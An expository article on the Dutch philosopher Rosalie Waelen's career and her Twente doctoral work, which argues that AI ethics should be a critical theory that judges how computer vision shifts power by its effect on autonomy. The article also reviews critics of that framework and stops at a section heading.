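# Rosalie Waelen: from a Twente doctorate on computer vision to Bonn's Sustainable AI Lab

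## Philosophy studies and the start of the doctorate at Twente (to 2022)

Rosalie Waelen is a philosopher from the Netherlands who works on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI). Her best-known argument is that AI ethics, the study of how AI applications affect people and societies, should work as a critical theory. This means examining how a technology shifts power and judging that shift by its effect on people's autonomy, their ability to follow their own judgement and shape their own lives. Waelen made this argument at length in her doctoral thesis at the University of Twente, *The Power of Computer Vision* (2023). The thesis uses computer vision, the part of AI that automates the analysis of images and video, as its test case. Since 2023 she has been a researcher at the University of Bonn's Sustainable AI Lab, where she has also written on automation and the future of work.

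### Leuven, Linköping and the post at Twente

According to the CV on the University of Bonn's website (2025), Waelen completed a bachelor's degree in Philosophy and Political Science at KU Leuven in Belgium in July 2017 and a master's in Philosophy there in July 2018. In June 2019 she completed a second master's, in Applied Ethics, at Linköping University in Sweden, which also gave her an achievement award for excellence in the one-year programme. Applied ethics deals with moral problems in particular fields, such as euthanasia in medicine or experiments on human subjects in research. Linköping University's course description, *Master´s Programme in Applied Ethics, 60 credits*, lists global justice, life-and-death decisions in healthcare and responsibility for future generations among its questions.

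Waelen began her doctorate in Twente's philosophy section in September 2019. Philip Brey, professor of philosophy and ethics of technology, supervised it, and Y.J. Erden, also a philosopher at Twente, joined as co-supervisor about halfway through. Brey had already written about facial recognition in public places in a 2004 article. As Waelen recounts, he discussed error, function creep (the spread of a system to purposes beyond its original one) and privacy, which he thought was the most serious obstacle.

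The money came from the European Union through a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Innovative Training Network, a scheme that pays for a group of doctoral researchers spread over several institutions. The network was called PROTECT, short for "Protecting Personal Data Amidst Big Data Innovation". According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, the analysis of personal data was growing faster than public debate and regulation could follow, and individuals and small companies were struggling to judge what their use of data involved. In response, PROTECT set out to train 14 doctoral researchers who could combine law, ethics and knowledge engineering, the branch of computer science that puts knowledge into structured forms a machine can process. Their host institutions were in Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Belgium.

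The project's report for 2021 to 2024, CORDIS's *Protecting Personal Data Amidst Big Data Innovation*, describes lawyers looking for inconsistencies in legislation and knowledge engineers building shared vocabularies for exchanging data. The ethicists were to start from case studies of specific technologies and work towards theoretical frameworks that policymakers could apply. Waelen's thesis likewise combines a single technology with a general framework. Through the network, she also found a co-author, Michał Wieczorek, with whom she published a 2022 paper on gender bias in AI.

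Twente had advertised three PROTECT posts in May 2019, and one of them fits Waelen's project closely. The University of Twente's *PhD funding, AI ethics (Twente, NL; Dublin, IE)* (2019) describes its topic as the ethics of using AI and large data sets to analyse what people say and write, and video footage of them. Candidates could work on video and images alone. Brey would supervise, and the department promised "significant freedom" in choosing questions, theories and methods. It thought little ethical analysis existed in this area. The post ran for four years full-time. EU rules excluded anyone who had spent more than 12 of the previous 36 months in the Netherlands, though Dutch graduates of foreign universities could apply.

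### From video analytics to computer vision

The project's early label was video analytics, meaning software that analyses footage, typically from surveillance cameras, and either alerts a human operator when something happens or works without one. The centre for technology ethics that Twente shares with three other Dutch universities describes the project on its page *Rosalie Waelen* (4TU.Ethics) as a study of video analytics "in relation to power". Power also appears in the title of Waelen's first listed publication, "De macht van de camera" ("The power of the camera"), a September 2020 essay in the Dutch-language magazine *Streven*.

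Waelen's change of label from video analytics to computer vision is visible in her writing from 2022. A book chapter she wrote with Brey that year still has "facial recognition and video analytics" in its title. In March, Waelen (2022) wrote of cameras "powered by computer vision technology" in *Self-Censorship around Smart Cameras*, a short post for the shared ethics centre, but the author's note still gave her subject as video analytics. In her 2023 thesis, the subject is computer vision throughout.

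These records don't include a reason for the change. It may partly be one of vocabulary, since Waelen remarks that "video analytics", "smart cameras" and several other terms often refer to the same applications. But the scope also grew, because computer vision covers still images as well as video, and the thesis covers its uses beyond surveillance, in business, healthcare and household devices. The focus on people stayed, as the 2019 post was about images of individuals and the thesis concentrates on applications that analyse persons.

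The thesis explains computer vision from its beginnings, because how the technology works matters for the ethics. In the summer of 1966, the mathematician Seymour Papert set a group of students at MIT to write programs that would separate the objects in an image from the background. The final goal was to name the objects. Most people can do this easily, but computer scientists worked for decades on getting computers to do it, and progress was slow.

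The convolutional neural network, the method that broke through, dates from the 1980s. It passes an image through layers that each pick out more complex features than the one before. The last stage gives every category a confidence score, and the category with the highest score becomes the answer. The network learns its categories from examples, and for a long time researchers lacked both the examples and the computing power. ImageNet, a database that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li started in 2006, supplied the examples. By 2010 it held eleven million images in more than 15,000 categories, labelled by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

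ImageNet also ran a yearly contest. The scoring was lenient, since an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the program's top five. The winning programs of 2010 and 2011 used an older technique and reached 72 and 74 per cent accuracy. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet reached 85 per cent, and the result turned AI research as a whole towards deep learning, the family of methods that includes such networks. By 2017, 29 of the 38 competing teams scored above 95 per cent.

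"Computer vision" is a collective name for several tasks:

- Segmentation groups the pixels that seem to belong together.
- Localisation marks where objects are in the image, usually with a box.
- Detection looks for a given type of thing, such as human faces.
- Identification picks out one particular face, number plate or handwriting, and needs earlier data on it to do so.
- Classification assigns a category to what the system has found.
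- Tracking follows something through successive video frames.

"Facial recognition" can mean identifying whose face is in a picture or inferring traits such as age, race or emotion from the face. Waelen considers inferring traits, like analysing behaviour from gait, gesture or gaze, more interpretative than identification. It can go wrong because someone has to decide which categories exist and which pictures belong in them. Waelen draws on a 2019 essay by Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who found 2,833 subcategories of "person" in ImageNet, including separate ones for assistant professors and associate professors, although a face doesn't show academic rank.

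Waelen's examples of computer vision applications vary widely. Police forces use the technology to find suspects, and some Chinese schools have tried classroom cameras that record whether pupils are paying attention. Amazon has used it to open shops without checkouts. Doctors can use it to search scans for tumours, and blind people can use it to hear descriptions of their surroundings. Most people will have encountered it in photo filters or in phones that unlock by recognising their owner's face.

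### Ethics by principles

When Waelen started at Twente, the usual way to assess such applications was the principled approach. A company, government or expert group draws up a list of values, and developers or reviewers check an AI system against each one. The lists are similar, and Waelen relies on a 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues for the common entries: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (doing no harm), responsibility, and privacy. The lists work as soft law, so nobody is bound to follow them.

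A reviewer assessing the privacy of a face scanner at an airport's border control would ask who stores the images and for how long. To assess fairness, the reviewer would ask about error rates, since many facial recognition systems have been less accurate on women and people of colour than on white men. A Black woman may therefore have to wait for a manual check while others walk through. To assess transparency, the reviewer would ask whether travellers know what the scanner does. These are sensible questions, but the list does not relate them to one another or help when two of the values conflict.

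The approach is modelled on medicine, where four principles (respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) have long guided ethical review. Mittelstadt objected in 2019 that the AI lists lacked the common goal that medicine's principles have and were too abstract to apply in practice. Later critics cited by Waelen added that companies could sign up to principles for appearances' sake, a practice known as ethics washing, and that the lists left out politics and social context.

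Computer vision received little attention in this literature. Waelen searched the general works on AI ethics and found that two standard encyclopedia entries, from 2020 and 2021, each referred to facial recognition once and never mentioned computer vision by name. Only two sources, a master's thesis and a conference paper, both from 2017, dealt with the ethics of computer vision in general. Facial recognition alone had a larger literature, mostly about privacy and discrimination.

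### The Frankfurt School

Waelen set critical theory against the principled approach. Critical theory is the work of the Frankfurt School, a line of German social philosophers who took up Karl Marx's demand that philosophy should change the world as well as interpret it. Its goal is emancipation, or overcoming the forms of power that keep people from ruling their own lives. Max Horkheimer, who did much to establish the school, wanted philosophers to pursue "man's emancipation from slavery" together with historians, economists and psychologists.

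The school's method is immanent critique. The critic argues from a society's existing conditions and struggles to how things should be, without measuring that society against a finished picture of the ideal one. When the subject is a technology, the critic takes something its makers present as progress and asks whether it also takes power away from people.

Waelen distinguishes generations within the school by what each one studied. The first, which included Horkheimer, Theodor Adorno, Walter Benjamin and Herbert Marcuse, criticised modern capitalism, and later the Enlightenment and a mass culture in which individuality was being lost. In the second generation, Jürgen Habermas turned to democracy and to power in communication. His student Axel Honneth made recognition the central topic. Honneth argued that people need others to affirm them and that many social conflicts are struggles over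 who receives that affirmation. Rainer Forst, whom Waelen places in the fourth generation, has developed a theory of justice around justification.

Only the first generation wrote explicitly about technology, mostly in connection with capitalism, and Waelen considers those critiques too remote from AI to be directly relevant. Applying the tradition to facial recognition or smart cameras would therefore require new work.

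### The PhD council, The Hague and Toronto

In 2021 Waelen represented Twente on the PhD council of 4TU.Ethics, the centre whose website published her profile and the smart-camera post. The technical universities of Delft, Eindhoven and Twente founded the centre in 2007, according to the University of Twente, and Wageningen joined later. The council had four members in 2021 and held many of its events online because of the pandemic lockdowns.

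From October 2021 to January 2022 Waelen was a visiting researcher at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, which studies the effects of science and technology on society. In its advertisement, Twente had planned for two months there. With support from Linda Kool and Jurriën Hamer, she worked on a series of interviews about AI and manipulation. The Rathenau Instituut's announcement, *New blog series on AI and manipulation*, set out three questions: what makes manipulation a moral problem, how AI can be used to manipulate, and how the law should respond.

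The Rathenau Instituut published the first instalment, *AI and manipulation*, under Waelen's name on 8 April 2022. In it, Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft, places manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. He defines it as negligent influence, in which the manipulator wants a result and takes no care over the other person's motives. Tjerk Timan, a policy analyst at the research organisation TNO, looks at the person being manipulated, who lacks some knowledge that the manipulator exploits.

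Waelen writes that legislators should prohibit manipulative AI as far as they can if manipulation is wrong in itself, but need only deal with particular cases if the wrong lies in its effects. The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 prohibited manipulation only where it led to physical or psychological harm, so Waelen reads it as a rule about effects. Timan thought such a rule would be hard to use, because a person can hardly prove psychological damage from a hidden algorithm on a platform they joined voluntarily, and because most of the harm builds up gradually, whereas the draft dealt with single instances. The Rathenau Instituut's *Five conclusions about AI and manipulation*, which closed the series, left open whether regulating the effects is enough.

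Less than three weeks before that first interview, Waelen published a post on smart cameras that describes a case neither view of manipulation covers. People who know that a camera can infer their identity and mood may start to behave differently, simply because this makes them uncomfortable. Waelen writes that nobody has manipulated or coerced them, but that something still seems wrong because their freedom to be their authentic selves is at stake. The post is too short for Waelen to explain what kind of power this would be.

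From May to July 2022, Waelen was a visiting graduate student at the University of Toronto's Institute for the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology, where Karina Vold supervised her. By then, *Philosophy & Technology* had published the article in which she argued that AI ethics is a critical theory.

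## The argument that AI ethics is a critical theory (2022 to 2023)

In her 2022 article, "Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory", Waelen described what AI ethics already is. She argued that people who write principles for AI share a goal they rarely state, and that critical theorists have the same goal. In *Why AI ethics is a critical theory*, a short summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website, Waelen (2022) linked the field to the fear that new technologies will overpower mankind. She turned to what AI ethics should become in a book chapter the following year, *A critical approach to AI ethics*. The field's task, Waelen (2023) argued, is to make sure that AI "empowers rather than controls us". The article and the chapter both went into her thesis in edited form, and the thesis is fuller on several points.

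### Three marks of a critical theory

In the thesis, Waelen identifies three features of a critical theory: a practical aim, the method of immanent critique and the goal of emancipation. AI ethics clearly has a practical aim, since people write guidelines to change how companies and governments build and use AI. The goal of emancipation is less obvious because the guidelines seldom mention it, so Waelen goes through the common principles and argues that each one either gives people power or protects them from the power of others.

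She says much less about whether AI ethicists already practise immanent critique. In the thesis's conclusion, she contrasts her approach, which looks for problems within a particular use of AI, with the principled approach, which starts from problems formulated beforehand. By that account, the dominant way of doing AI ethics lacks one of the three marks. The argument therefore supports a weaker claim than the one in the article's title: AI ethics resembles a critical theory in its aims but would have to change its method to become one. Waelen comes close to saying this when she calls her proposal "a paradigm change" and suggests renaming the field "critical AI studies".

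### Four kinds of power

Philosophers disagree about whether social structures can have power or only agents can, whether people can exercise it unintentionally, and whether it always involves a conflict of interests. The political theorist Steven Lukes concluded that power is an essentially contested concept, one whose meaning will always be in dispute. Waelen instead follows Mark Haugaard, who treats power as a "family resemblance" concept. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that the things people call games overlap in various ways without all sharing one feature. On this view, several definitions of power can coexist, provided each captures something the others miss. In 2019, Faridun Sattarov applied Haugaard's pluralism to technology using four kinds of power, which Waelen adopts.

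A landlord who could evict a tenant has dispositional power, the capacity to bring about significant outcomes, even if the eviction never happens. Waelen takes this idea from Peter Morriss, who warned against confusing power with its exercise or with the resources behind it. An AI system may therefore give someone power, but it is not itself power.

A landlord who threatens eviction to make a tenant accept a higher rent is exercising episodic power. Under Robert Dahl's classic 1957 definition, one party has power over another if it can get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Lukes's 1974 definition required that the effect go against the other party's interests. He later accepted Morriss's criticism and agreed that power is a capacity and that people can also use it to benefit others.

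The threat works because housing law permits evictions and the tenant has few other places to go. This is systemic power, which lies in laws, norms and institutions. Clarissa Hayward wanted to "de-face" power, meaning that researchers should stop looking for the person who holds it and study the social boundaries that limit what anyone can do. Hayward meant this as an argument against the dispositional and episodic views, but Waelen thinks the views complement each other. She draws on the philosopher Amy Allen, who holds that social forces explain why some people gain abilities that others lack.

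Finally, constitutive power shapes people's behaviour, views and identity. For example, a tenant may learn never to complain and come to regard this as good manners. The best-known source of the idea is Michel Foucault's work on discipline. Feminist philosophers have used the idea to study how subordination shapes both women's identities and society's expectations of them.

### Rewriting the principles

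Waelen took the common principles from a 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues, who compared 84 sets of AI guidelines and found eleven groups of values.

| Principle | Guidelines naming it (of 84) | Waelen's reading in terms of power |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Ability to know and control how AI affects oneself |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Protection from unacceptable systemic or episodic power |
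| Non-maleficence | 60 | Protection for people who can no longer avoid AI |
| Responsibility | 60 | Safeguard against abuse of the power AI gives |
| Privacy | 47 | Ability to control one's information and who has access to it |
| Beneficence | 41 | Same as non-maleficence |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Ability to rule oneself, and absence of others' power |
| Trust | 28 | Assurance that the powerful will not take advantage |
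| Sustainability | 14 | Fits only in part |
| Dignity | 13 | No separate reading |
| Solidarity | 6 | Same as justice |

People usually defend transparency by its effects, such as less harm and more trust, but Waelen looks at what it does for the person concerned. Someone who can find out how a system reached a decision about them, or why it showed them a certain news article, has what she calls epistemic agency. They know how AI affects them and can do more about it. Because epistemic agency is an ability, a call for transparency is a call for dispositional power.

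The two common definitions of privacy, control over one's information and restricted access to oneself, also describe something a person is able to do. AI threatens this ability because companies use it to collect and analyse large amounts of personal data, including new types.

Waelen treats justice as a matter of the power that others hold over people. If a biased system keeps marking members of one group as potential criminals, the police officer who acts on the result exercises episodic power over them. But she connects justice mainly with the systemic power that shapes which opportunities different groups have. She also includes the gap between countries that can afford to develop AI and those that can't. Justice therefore serves emancipation by protecting people, whereas transparency and privacy do so by giving them abilities.

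Waelen admits that she can't define sustainability in terms of power as easily or adequately as the other principles. Protecting the environment can mean protecting the living conditions of people, including future generations, which has some connection with emancipation. It can also mean protecting ecosystems for their own sake, which has no connection with emancipation.

This shows that most of the principles can be described in terms of power, but not that they are fundamentally about power. Waelen deliberately uses a very broad concept of power, and almost anything that benefits a person also increases what that person is able to do. Privacy or transparency could be described about as well in terms of capabilities, meaning what people are freely able to do and be. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum developed the capability approach to assess quality of life, and Emanuele Ratti, a philosopher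 at the University of Bristol, uses it as the running example in a survey of the field. If both descriptions work, neither can show which concern is more fundamental.

Non-maleficence loses the most meaning when restated in terms of power. Waelen reasons that people can hardly escape AI any more, so asking that it do no harm is asking for an acceptable power relation. But if a program misreads a scan and a patient goes untreated, the main thing wrong is that the patient gets sicker, which would be bad even if the patient had freely chosen the program over a doctor. Sustainability helps Waelen's argument even though it doesn't fit her account well. A concept of power that could absorb any value would have absorbed sustainability too, so her claim is at least specific enough to fail in some cases.

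A field also needs more than an emancipatory aim to be a critical theory. Medical ethicists defend people's autonomy and try to change practice, but this alone doesn't make medical ethics a branch of the Frankfurt School. Waelen answers that AI ethicists take on social and political questions as well as strictly ethical ones. That is true of much of the field, but she also criticises the principled approach for handling such questions badly. The method in her 2023 chapter doesn't depend on the earlier claim that AI ethics is a critical theory, and Waelen notes that a reader can reject her description of the field and still find the method useful.

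### Machine ethics, moral status and existential risk

Some questions about AI do not appear in the guidelines. Machine ethicists ask what norms AI systems should follow, other philosophers ask whether such systems could deserve rights, and a third debate is about whether AI poses an existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. Waelen's thesis defines AI ethics in a way that excludes machine ethics, but she argues that all three debates reflect a concern about where humans stand in relation to AI's power, because they deal with how people should relate to the technology and keep control of it.

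This describes the debate on existential risk fairly well, since loss of control is one of its main themes. However, Waelen says she does not credit AI with the agency to seek power. In her account, people use AI to exercise power, or AI changes power relations as a side effect. Many arguments about existential risk concern AI systems that pursue their own goals against people's wishes, and she did not design her four kinds of power for that case.

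Her reading fits the debates about AI's moral status less well. Whether an AI system could be harmed or wronged is a question about the system's interests, and someone could care about the answer without worrying about human control. Waelen covers these debates in one paragraph and does not discuss specific arguments.

### Autonomy as the measure

Power is part of all social life, so finding it somewhere doesn't show that anything is wrong. Parents have power over their children, and employers have power over their staff. Allen and the philosopher Seyla Benhabib hold that a critical theory needs an account of autonomy as well as an account of power, so that people using the theory can judge the power relations they find. Waelen agrees, and sorts definitions of autonomy into two groups.

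Self-legislation is the ability to follow one's own judgement. Immanuel Kant understood it as acting on a moral law that people find within themselves. Jürgen Habermas kept the idea but held that people have to work out what is right in discussion with others.

Self-development is the ability to become someone. G.W.F. Hegel and Marx hold that people achieve it through work, while Benhabib holds that they achieve it by shaping and telling their own life story. Waelen prefers Benhabib's version because it doesn't assume that everyone has a fixed core self to discover. She adds, following feminist philosophers, that other people influence and support this process.

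Waelen uses both senses because AI can affect either. People who leave everyday decisions to a program may start to follow its judgement and forget how to make those decisions themselves. People who have lost control of their data no longer decide what others know about them or how others interpret it, so they have less say in their own story. Groups can also have autonomy in her sense, which matters for some of her examples.

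### A framework of four questions

The framework in the 2023 chapter has two steps. The reviewer begins by asking one question about an AI application for each kind of power:

- Dispositional power: how does the application disempower people?
- Episodic power: how could someone use it to force, coerce, manipulate or persuade others, or to exercise authority over them?
- Systemic power: how does it tie into power relations that exist in society?
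- Constitutive power: how could it shape people's behaviour, thoughts and identity?

The reviewer then considers what each answer means for self-legislation and self-development. A fact about power is an ethical problem only if it affects autonomy.

Voice assistants are Waelen's example of dispositional power. Their makers sell them as empowering, and she partly agrees, since the devices take over chores and leave people time for more meaningful things. But a person who no longer filters information may lose the skill of judging it. The company can also use personal data to profile the user or share it with others, which weakens the user's control over how they present themselves.

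Personalised advertising can be a form of episodic power. Waelen considers an effective advertisement an ethical issue only when it significantly influences someone's autonomy, as when they buy things they don't need and can't afford. The advertiser has then affected both the person's judgement and their ability to reach their long-term goals.

Waelen discusses surveillance capitalism as an example of systemic power. The term is Shoshana Zuboff's name for a business model in which companies turn everyday behaviour, from search queries to supermarket trips, into data and sell what they make from it. Individuals lose control of their data, but Waelen thinks society as a whole loses something too. She writes that technology companies have led people to believe that capitalism has to work this way in the 21st century, so people never get to decide together which kind of capitalism they want.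 Her argument needs evidence about what people believe, but she cites none. Her example of constitutive power is facial recognition, which may label people in ways that clash with how they see themselves.

The framework helps a reviewer do more than judge a product convenient or harmful, but it is less helpful when the product's effects conflict. The voice assistant gives its user more time to pursue their own plans but may weaken their judgement, and both matter to autonomy. Waelen gives no rule for weighing the two, and no threshold for when an advertiser's influence becomes significant. Lists of principles have the same difficulty, and measuring everything by autonomy only moves the conflict inside a single value.

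### Advantages over principles

Waelen claims three advantages for her approach over the principled one: it has an explicit goal, suits interdisciplinary and practical research better, and deals better with social problems.

The explicit goal is emancipation, which is meant to supply the common aim that Mittelstadt found missing. It gives reviewers a reason to care about each item on the list, but it may not make them harder to fool, since companies, as Waelen herself observes, already promise to empower their customers.

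People may also not share the goal of emancipation. In the 2022 article, Waelen allowed that an ethics built on Daoism, Confucianism or Ubuntu, a southern African philosophy of shared humanity, might put less weight on emancipating the individual. In her thesis, she replies that groups can be emancipated too. Wright (2022) was more optimistic in *Why AI Ethics Is a Critical Theory*, a sympathetic summary for the Montreal institute, and thought that Ubuntu fit well with the article's focus on humanity.

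Waelen argues that sociologists and political scientists already study power, so they and ethicists could work together more easily, which seems right. She adds that power, though still fairly abstract, is more tangible than ethical values and "arguably easier to study in practice". This claim is harder to defend for fairness, which researchers can already measure in several ways.

In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti recalls the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, defended it by citing calibration, meaning that a given score stands for the same risk in every group. The news organisation ProPublica cited predictive equality, which requires that the program wrongly label people as dangerous equally often in each group. Both sides could measure their criterion, though measurement couldn't settle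 which criterion mattered morally. Waelen offers no comparable measure of how much judgement a voice assistant takes from its user. She also acknowledges that the thesis contains no empirical case study, so the advantage remains untested.

Ratti also defends principles against the charge that they are too abstract, a criticism Waelen starts from. He argues that critics treat principles as rules that should tell a developer what to do, whereas people are supposed to weigh them. Like the articles of a constitution, they give a general direction, and each community has to work out its own standards from them. If he is right, the abstractness of principles is a poor reason to look for an alternative to them.

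Ratti also places Waelen closer to her opponents than she places herself. He cites the 2022 article as "principle-free" ethics but groups it with the principled approach under "ethics and AI", in which philosophers judge the tasks and goals of AI systems against external norms. He contrasts this with building norms into a system's design and with studying how a system and its surroundings change each other.

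In one of Ratti's cases, an American health-risk program rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients because it used past health care spending as a sign of need. Waelen's question about systemic power would lead a reviewer to unequal access to care, but the reviewer would also have to examine how the program worked to discover that this inequality had entered through the spending data.

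Waelen thinks principles are weakest on social problems. Developers can remove a bias from one dataset, but the prejudice that produced it will turn up in the next. She concedes that her own framework, which also examines one application at a time, "may not be of much support" with systemic problems. She answers that the framework is only half of the approach. The other half borrows concepts and theories from critical theory to ask larger questions, such as how much market power technology companies should have and how people could run the AI industry more democratically. This is a fair answer, but it means the claimed advantage comes from critical theory and has little to do with the four questions.

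Others have doubted that ethics is the right place to begin. In *Politicizing Data*, Asaro (2023) finds inherent weaknesses in examining power from an ethical perspective and in basing social policy on individual responsibility. He calls for theories of value that start from social values and theories of technology that start from systemic power. Waelen partly meets this demand, since she counts systemic power among her four kinds of power and allows that autonomy can be collective, but most of her examples end with the effect on a single person.

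Rainer Mühlhoff, a philosopher and mathematician at Osnabrück University, wants to keep the word "ethics" and change what ethicists do. Like Waelen, he considers AI ethics inadequate as a branch of applied ethics, because that tradition largely ignores power (*The Ethics of AI*, 2025). The book's closing chapter also sets out a two-step method, critique first and then norms, but his critique begins with the concept of AI itself and whose interests it serves. In *Manifesto for a Power-Aware Ethics of AI* (2025), he rejects the out-of-context question of whether a given application is good or bad and asks instead who profits from it, who gains power and who goes unheard.

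Waelen and Mühlhoff also disagree about the debates on AI systems as agents. Waelen reads these debates as expressions of a shared concern about AI's power, while Mühlhoff thinks that describing AI systems as moral agents, or as beings to whom people owe something, misleads the public and serves the industry. He treats the alignment problem, usually understood as the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values, as a problem about the companies that build and deploy these systems, and his solution is regulation. Waelen expects that her own approach will be difficult to turn into concrete legislation, and grants that principles may be more useful for writing policy.

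## The dissertation on computer vision and power (2022 to 2023)

Waelen defended *The Power of Computer Vision* at Twente on 27 September 2023. She asked what ethical and societal implications computer vision could have, and how critical theory can support a new way of studying the implications of AI. Her framework of four kinds of power comes first because she needed a method before she could study the technology. Bernd Stahl of the University of Nottingham, a member of the examining committee, had suggested in 2014 that critical theory could help assess information technology.

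Waelen wrote the core chapters as separate articles. Journals published the overview of computer vision (chapter 5) and the studies of cameras and facial recognition (chapters 6 and 7) in 2022 and 2023. Chapter 8, on data and exploitation, was still unpublished when she defended the dissertation. She wrote chapter 5 to fill the gap between work on AI in general and work on facial recognition alone. In each later chapter, she addresses a single problem using a method or theory from the critical tradition.

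### Six ways to lose power

Chapter 5 begins with dispositional power. Waelen finds six abilities that computer vision could weaken:

- Control of information: cameras read faces and gaits, so people could protect their data only by hiding their face or changing how they dress.
- Anonymity: a person may want to visit an LGBTQ bar or join a protest without family or colleagues finding out.
- Knowledge: few people can tell what a system could infer from their image, or what companies may legally do with it.
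- Self-description: when software assigns someone an age, gender or mood, that person loses the chance to say who they are and to leave out what they would rather keep private.
- Moral duty: if cameras catch every case of littering or jaywalking, people may obey only from fear of a penalty and never develop their own moral judgement. Waelen takes this argument from a 2005 paper by Hale.
- Skills: people who rely on software to identify faces or read emotions may forget how to do it themselves.

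The losses of control, anonymity, knowledge and self-description all follow from how the technology works. It turns a person's appearance into data, and people take their appearance everywhere they go. The argument about moral duty is weaker, because someone who would never litter can still act from duty when a camera is present. Hale's conclusion requires that people learn to act well only where they could act badly without being caught, and Waelen gives no evidence for that.

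Her findings on episodic power mostly concern surveillance. Software that analyses footage replaces paid operators, so many more people can afford constant monitoring. Parents can watch their children from work, insurers can assess a client's driving with a camera in the car, and a smart doorbell can film the neighbours' visitors. Shops can use facial analysis to aim advertisements at particular customers. Waelen objects only where the effect on someone's autonomy is disproportionate.

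In discussing systemic power, Waelen argues that computer vision extends surveillance capitalism from the internet into streets and shops, and that technology companies decide almost alone which applications enter people's lives. She adds that biased systems repeat existing injustices and that automation may leave some workers with skills nobody needs. She also includes the storage and processing of images. She admits that the central harm here is environmental, but argues that it also violates autonomy because activists have no chance against the industry. This argument seems strained, since the damage would be the same if no activist had objected.

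Constitutive power covers the norms that people absorb under surveillance, the tastes that personalised offers encourage, and the labels through which people come to see themselves. The thesis also uses the concept to answer a question that Waelen left open in the 2022 post on smart cameras. It counts a change of behaviour out of mere discomfort as an effect of constitutive power, which a camera can have even if nobody intended it.

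### A camera at work

One of Waelen's examples is a restaurant that uses cameras to check whether waiters smile at guests. She discusses workplace cameras mainly as episodic power, because an employer can use them to make staff behave in ways they otherwise wouldn't, but her other three questions apply as well. Waiters may not know what the software infers from their faces, and they have no chance to explain that a guest was rude. The system also reinforces a wider norm that service staff should look cheerful. In time, waiters may adopt its standard as their own idea of a good waiter.

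The second step is to ask how this affects autonomy. Waiters who smile because a camera is checking no longer do the job well of their own accord, which affects their self-legislation. The camera also signals distrust, which can take away their pride and pleasure in the work and so affect their self-development.

However, the same reasoning applies to another of Waelen's examples, a camera that checks whether builders are wearing helmets. This camera also makes workers do what they otherwise might not and may signal distrust, but most people would accept it because a helmet can save a life. To explain the difference, a reviewer has to weigh the loss of autonomy against the benefit, but chapter 5 deliberately covers only harms. Waelen acknowledges that the framework offers little guidance on how severe an effect is, and she leaves that to studies of particular applications.

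### How people learned to smile for the camera

In chapter 6 Waelen looks for evidence in the history of portraits. People rarely smiled in early ones. Victorians associated smiling with drunkards, children and the lower classes, and preferred a small mouth, so sitters said "prunes" where people now say "cheese". Following Christina Kotchemidova, Waelen credits Kodak with the change. The company brought out a one-dollar camera in 1900, advertised photography with pictures of happy people on holiday, and published advice on putting nervous sitters at ease. Waelen also mentions rival explanations, such as long exposure times and bad teeth, which may explain why people once kept a straight face but not why smiling became expected.

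Other institutions shaped photography. Police officers and scientists received manuals on how to take suitable pictures, and the historian John Tagg argues that photographs owe their status as evidence to such institutions. In 1890, pictures in the press led two American lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, to call for a legal right to privacy. Research on facial recognition began in the early 1960s with money from the US Department of Defense.

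Waelen concludes that cameras have changed how people behave, what they remember and how they see themselves, and that powerful institutions have steered those changes. She expects the same of newer applications. Augmented-reality glasses, which add information to what the wearer sees, would let their maker influence how people view the world. Emotion recognition could set norms for showing feelings, much as Kodak did for smiling.

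The history is better evidence for the lesson about institutions than for a warning about autonomy. Waelen chose her five contexts (private memories, journalism, research, surveillance and social media) because each shows cameras shaping people, so they can't be used to judge how often cameras have made little difference. The family album was also a gain by her own measure, because it gave ordinary households a new way to tell their own life story. She concedes that it may be hard to believe people are worse off.

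### Recognition and misrecognition

In computer science, recognising a face means matching it to a person or a category, while in the philosophical tradition that goes back to Hegel, recognition means affirming someone's identity or worth. Waelen (2022) argued in *The struggle for recognition in the age of facial recognition technology* that facial recognition can also fail people in this second sense. The article became chapter 7 of the thesis.

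Her main source is Honneth, whose theory she later also applied to AI workers. Honneth distinguishes three forms of recognition:

- Love, as between parent and child, acknowledges a person's needs and feelings and helps them develop self-confidence.
- Respect acknowledges someone as an autonomous person with rights and duties, and helps them develop self-respect.
- Esteem, which Honneth bases on solidarity, acknowledges a person's achievements and contributions to society, and helps them develop self-esteem.

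People need all three to flourish, so Honneth considers misrecognition an injustice. Charles Taylor makes a related distinction within public life between a politics of universalism, which demands equal rights for everyone, and a politics of difference, which demands regard for what makes a person or group distinct.

Waelen applies these ideas to three kinds of failure. The first is misidentification. Some systems match darker-skinned faces less accurately, so darker-skinned people are more likely to be wrongly suspected of crimes. A society that adopts such a system anyway treats them as less important than others, which denies them respect.

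Miscategorisation denies people esteem. In 2015 Google Photos labelled a selfie of Black users "gorillas", and Waelen argues that a single experience like this can damage someone's self-esteem. Software can also misrecognise people when it works as designed. If a clothes shop's system sorts customers into men and women, it may classify a non-binary customer as female and show them an offer on dresses. The customer then faces the stereotype they were trying to avoid, without having had a chance to describe themselves. Waelen doesn't count every mistake as misrecognition, and gives a misspelt name in a passport as an exception.

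*The Struggle for AI's Recognition* (Waelen and Wieczorek, 2022) applies Honneth's theory to gender bias. It argues that biased AI systems fail to recognise women's needs, rights and accomplishments, which correspond to Honneth's three forms of recognition. Chapter 7 leaves out one of these forms, love. According to Wright's (2022) summary of the paper for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the harm it describes is to women's self-development and self-worth, which ethical guidelines don't consider. Waelen and Wieczorek concluded that technical fixes are not enough and that people must also change how they grant and deny recognition to each other. This follows from the theory, since correcting a hiring program won't make a woman's colleagues value her work.

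### Can a machine misrecognise anyone?

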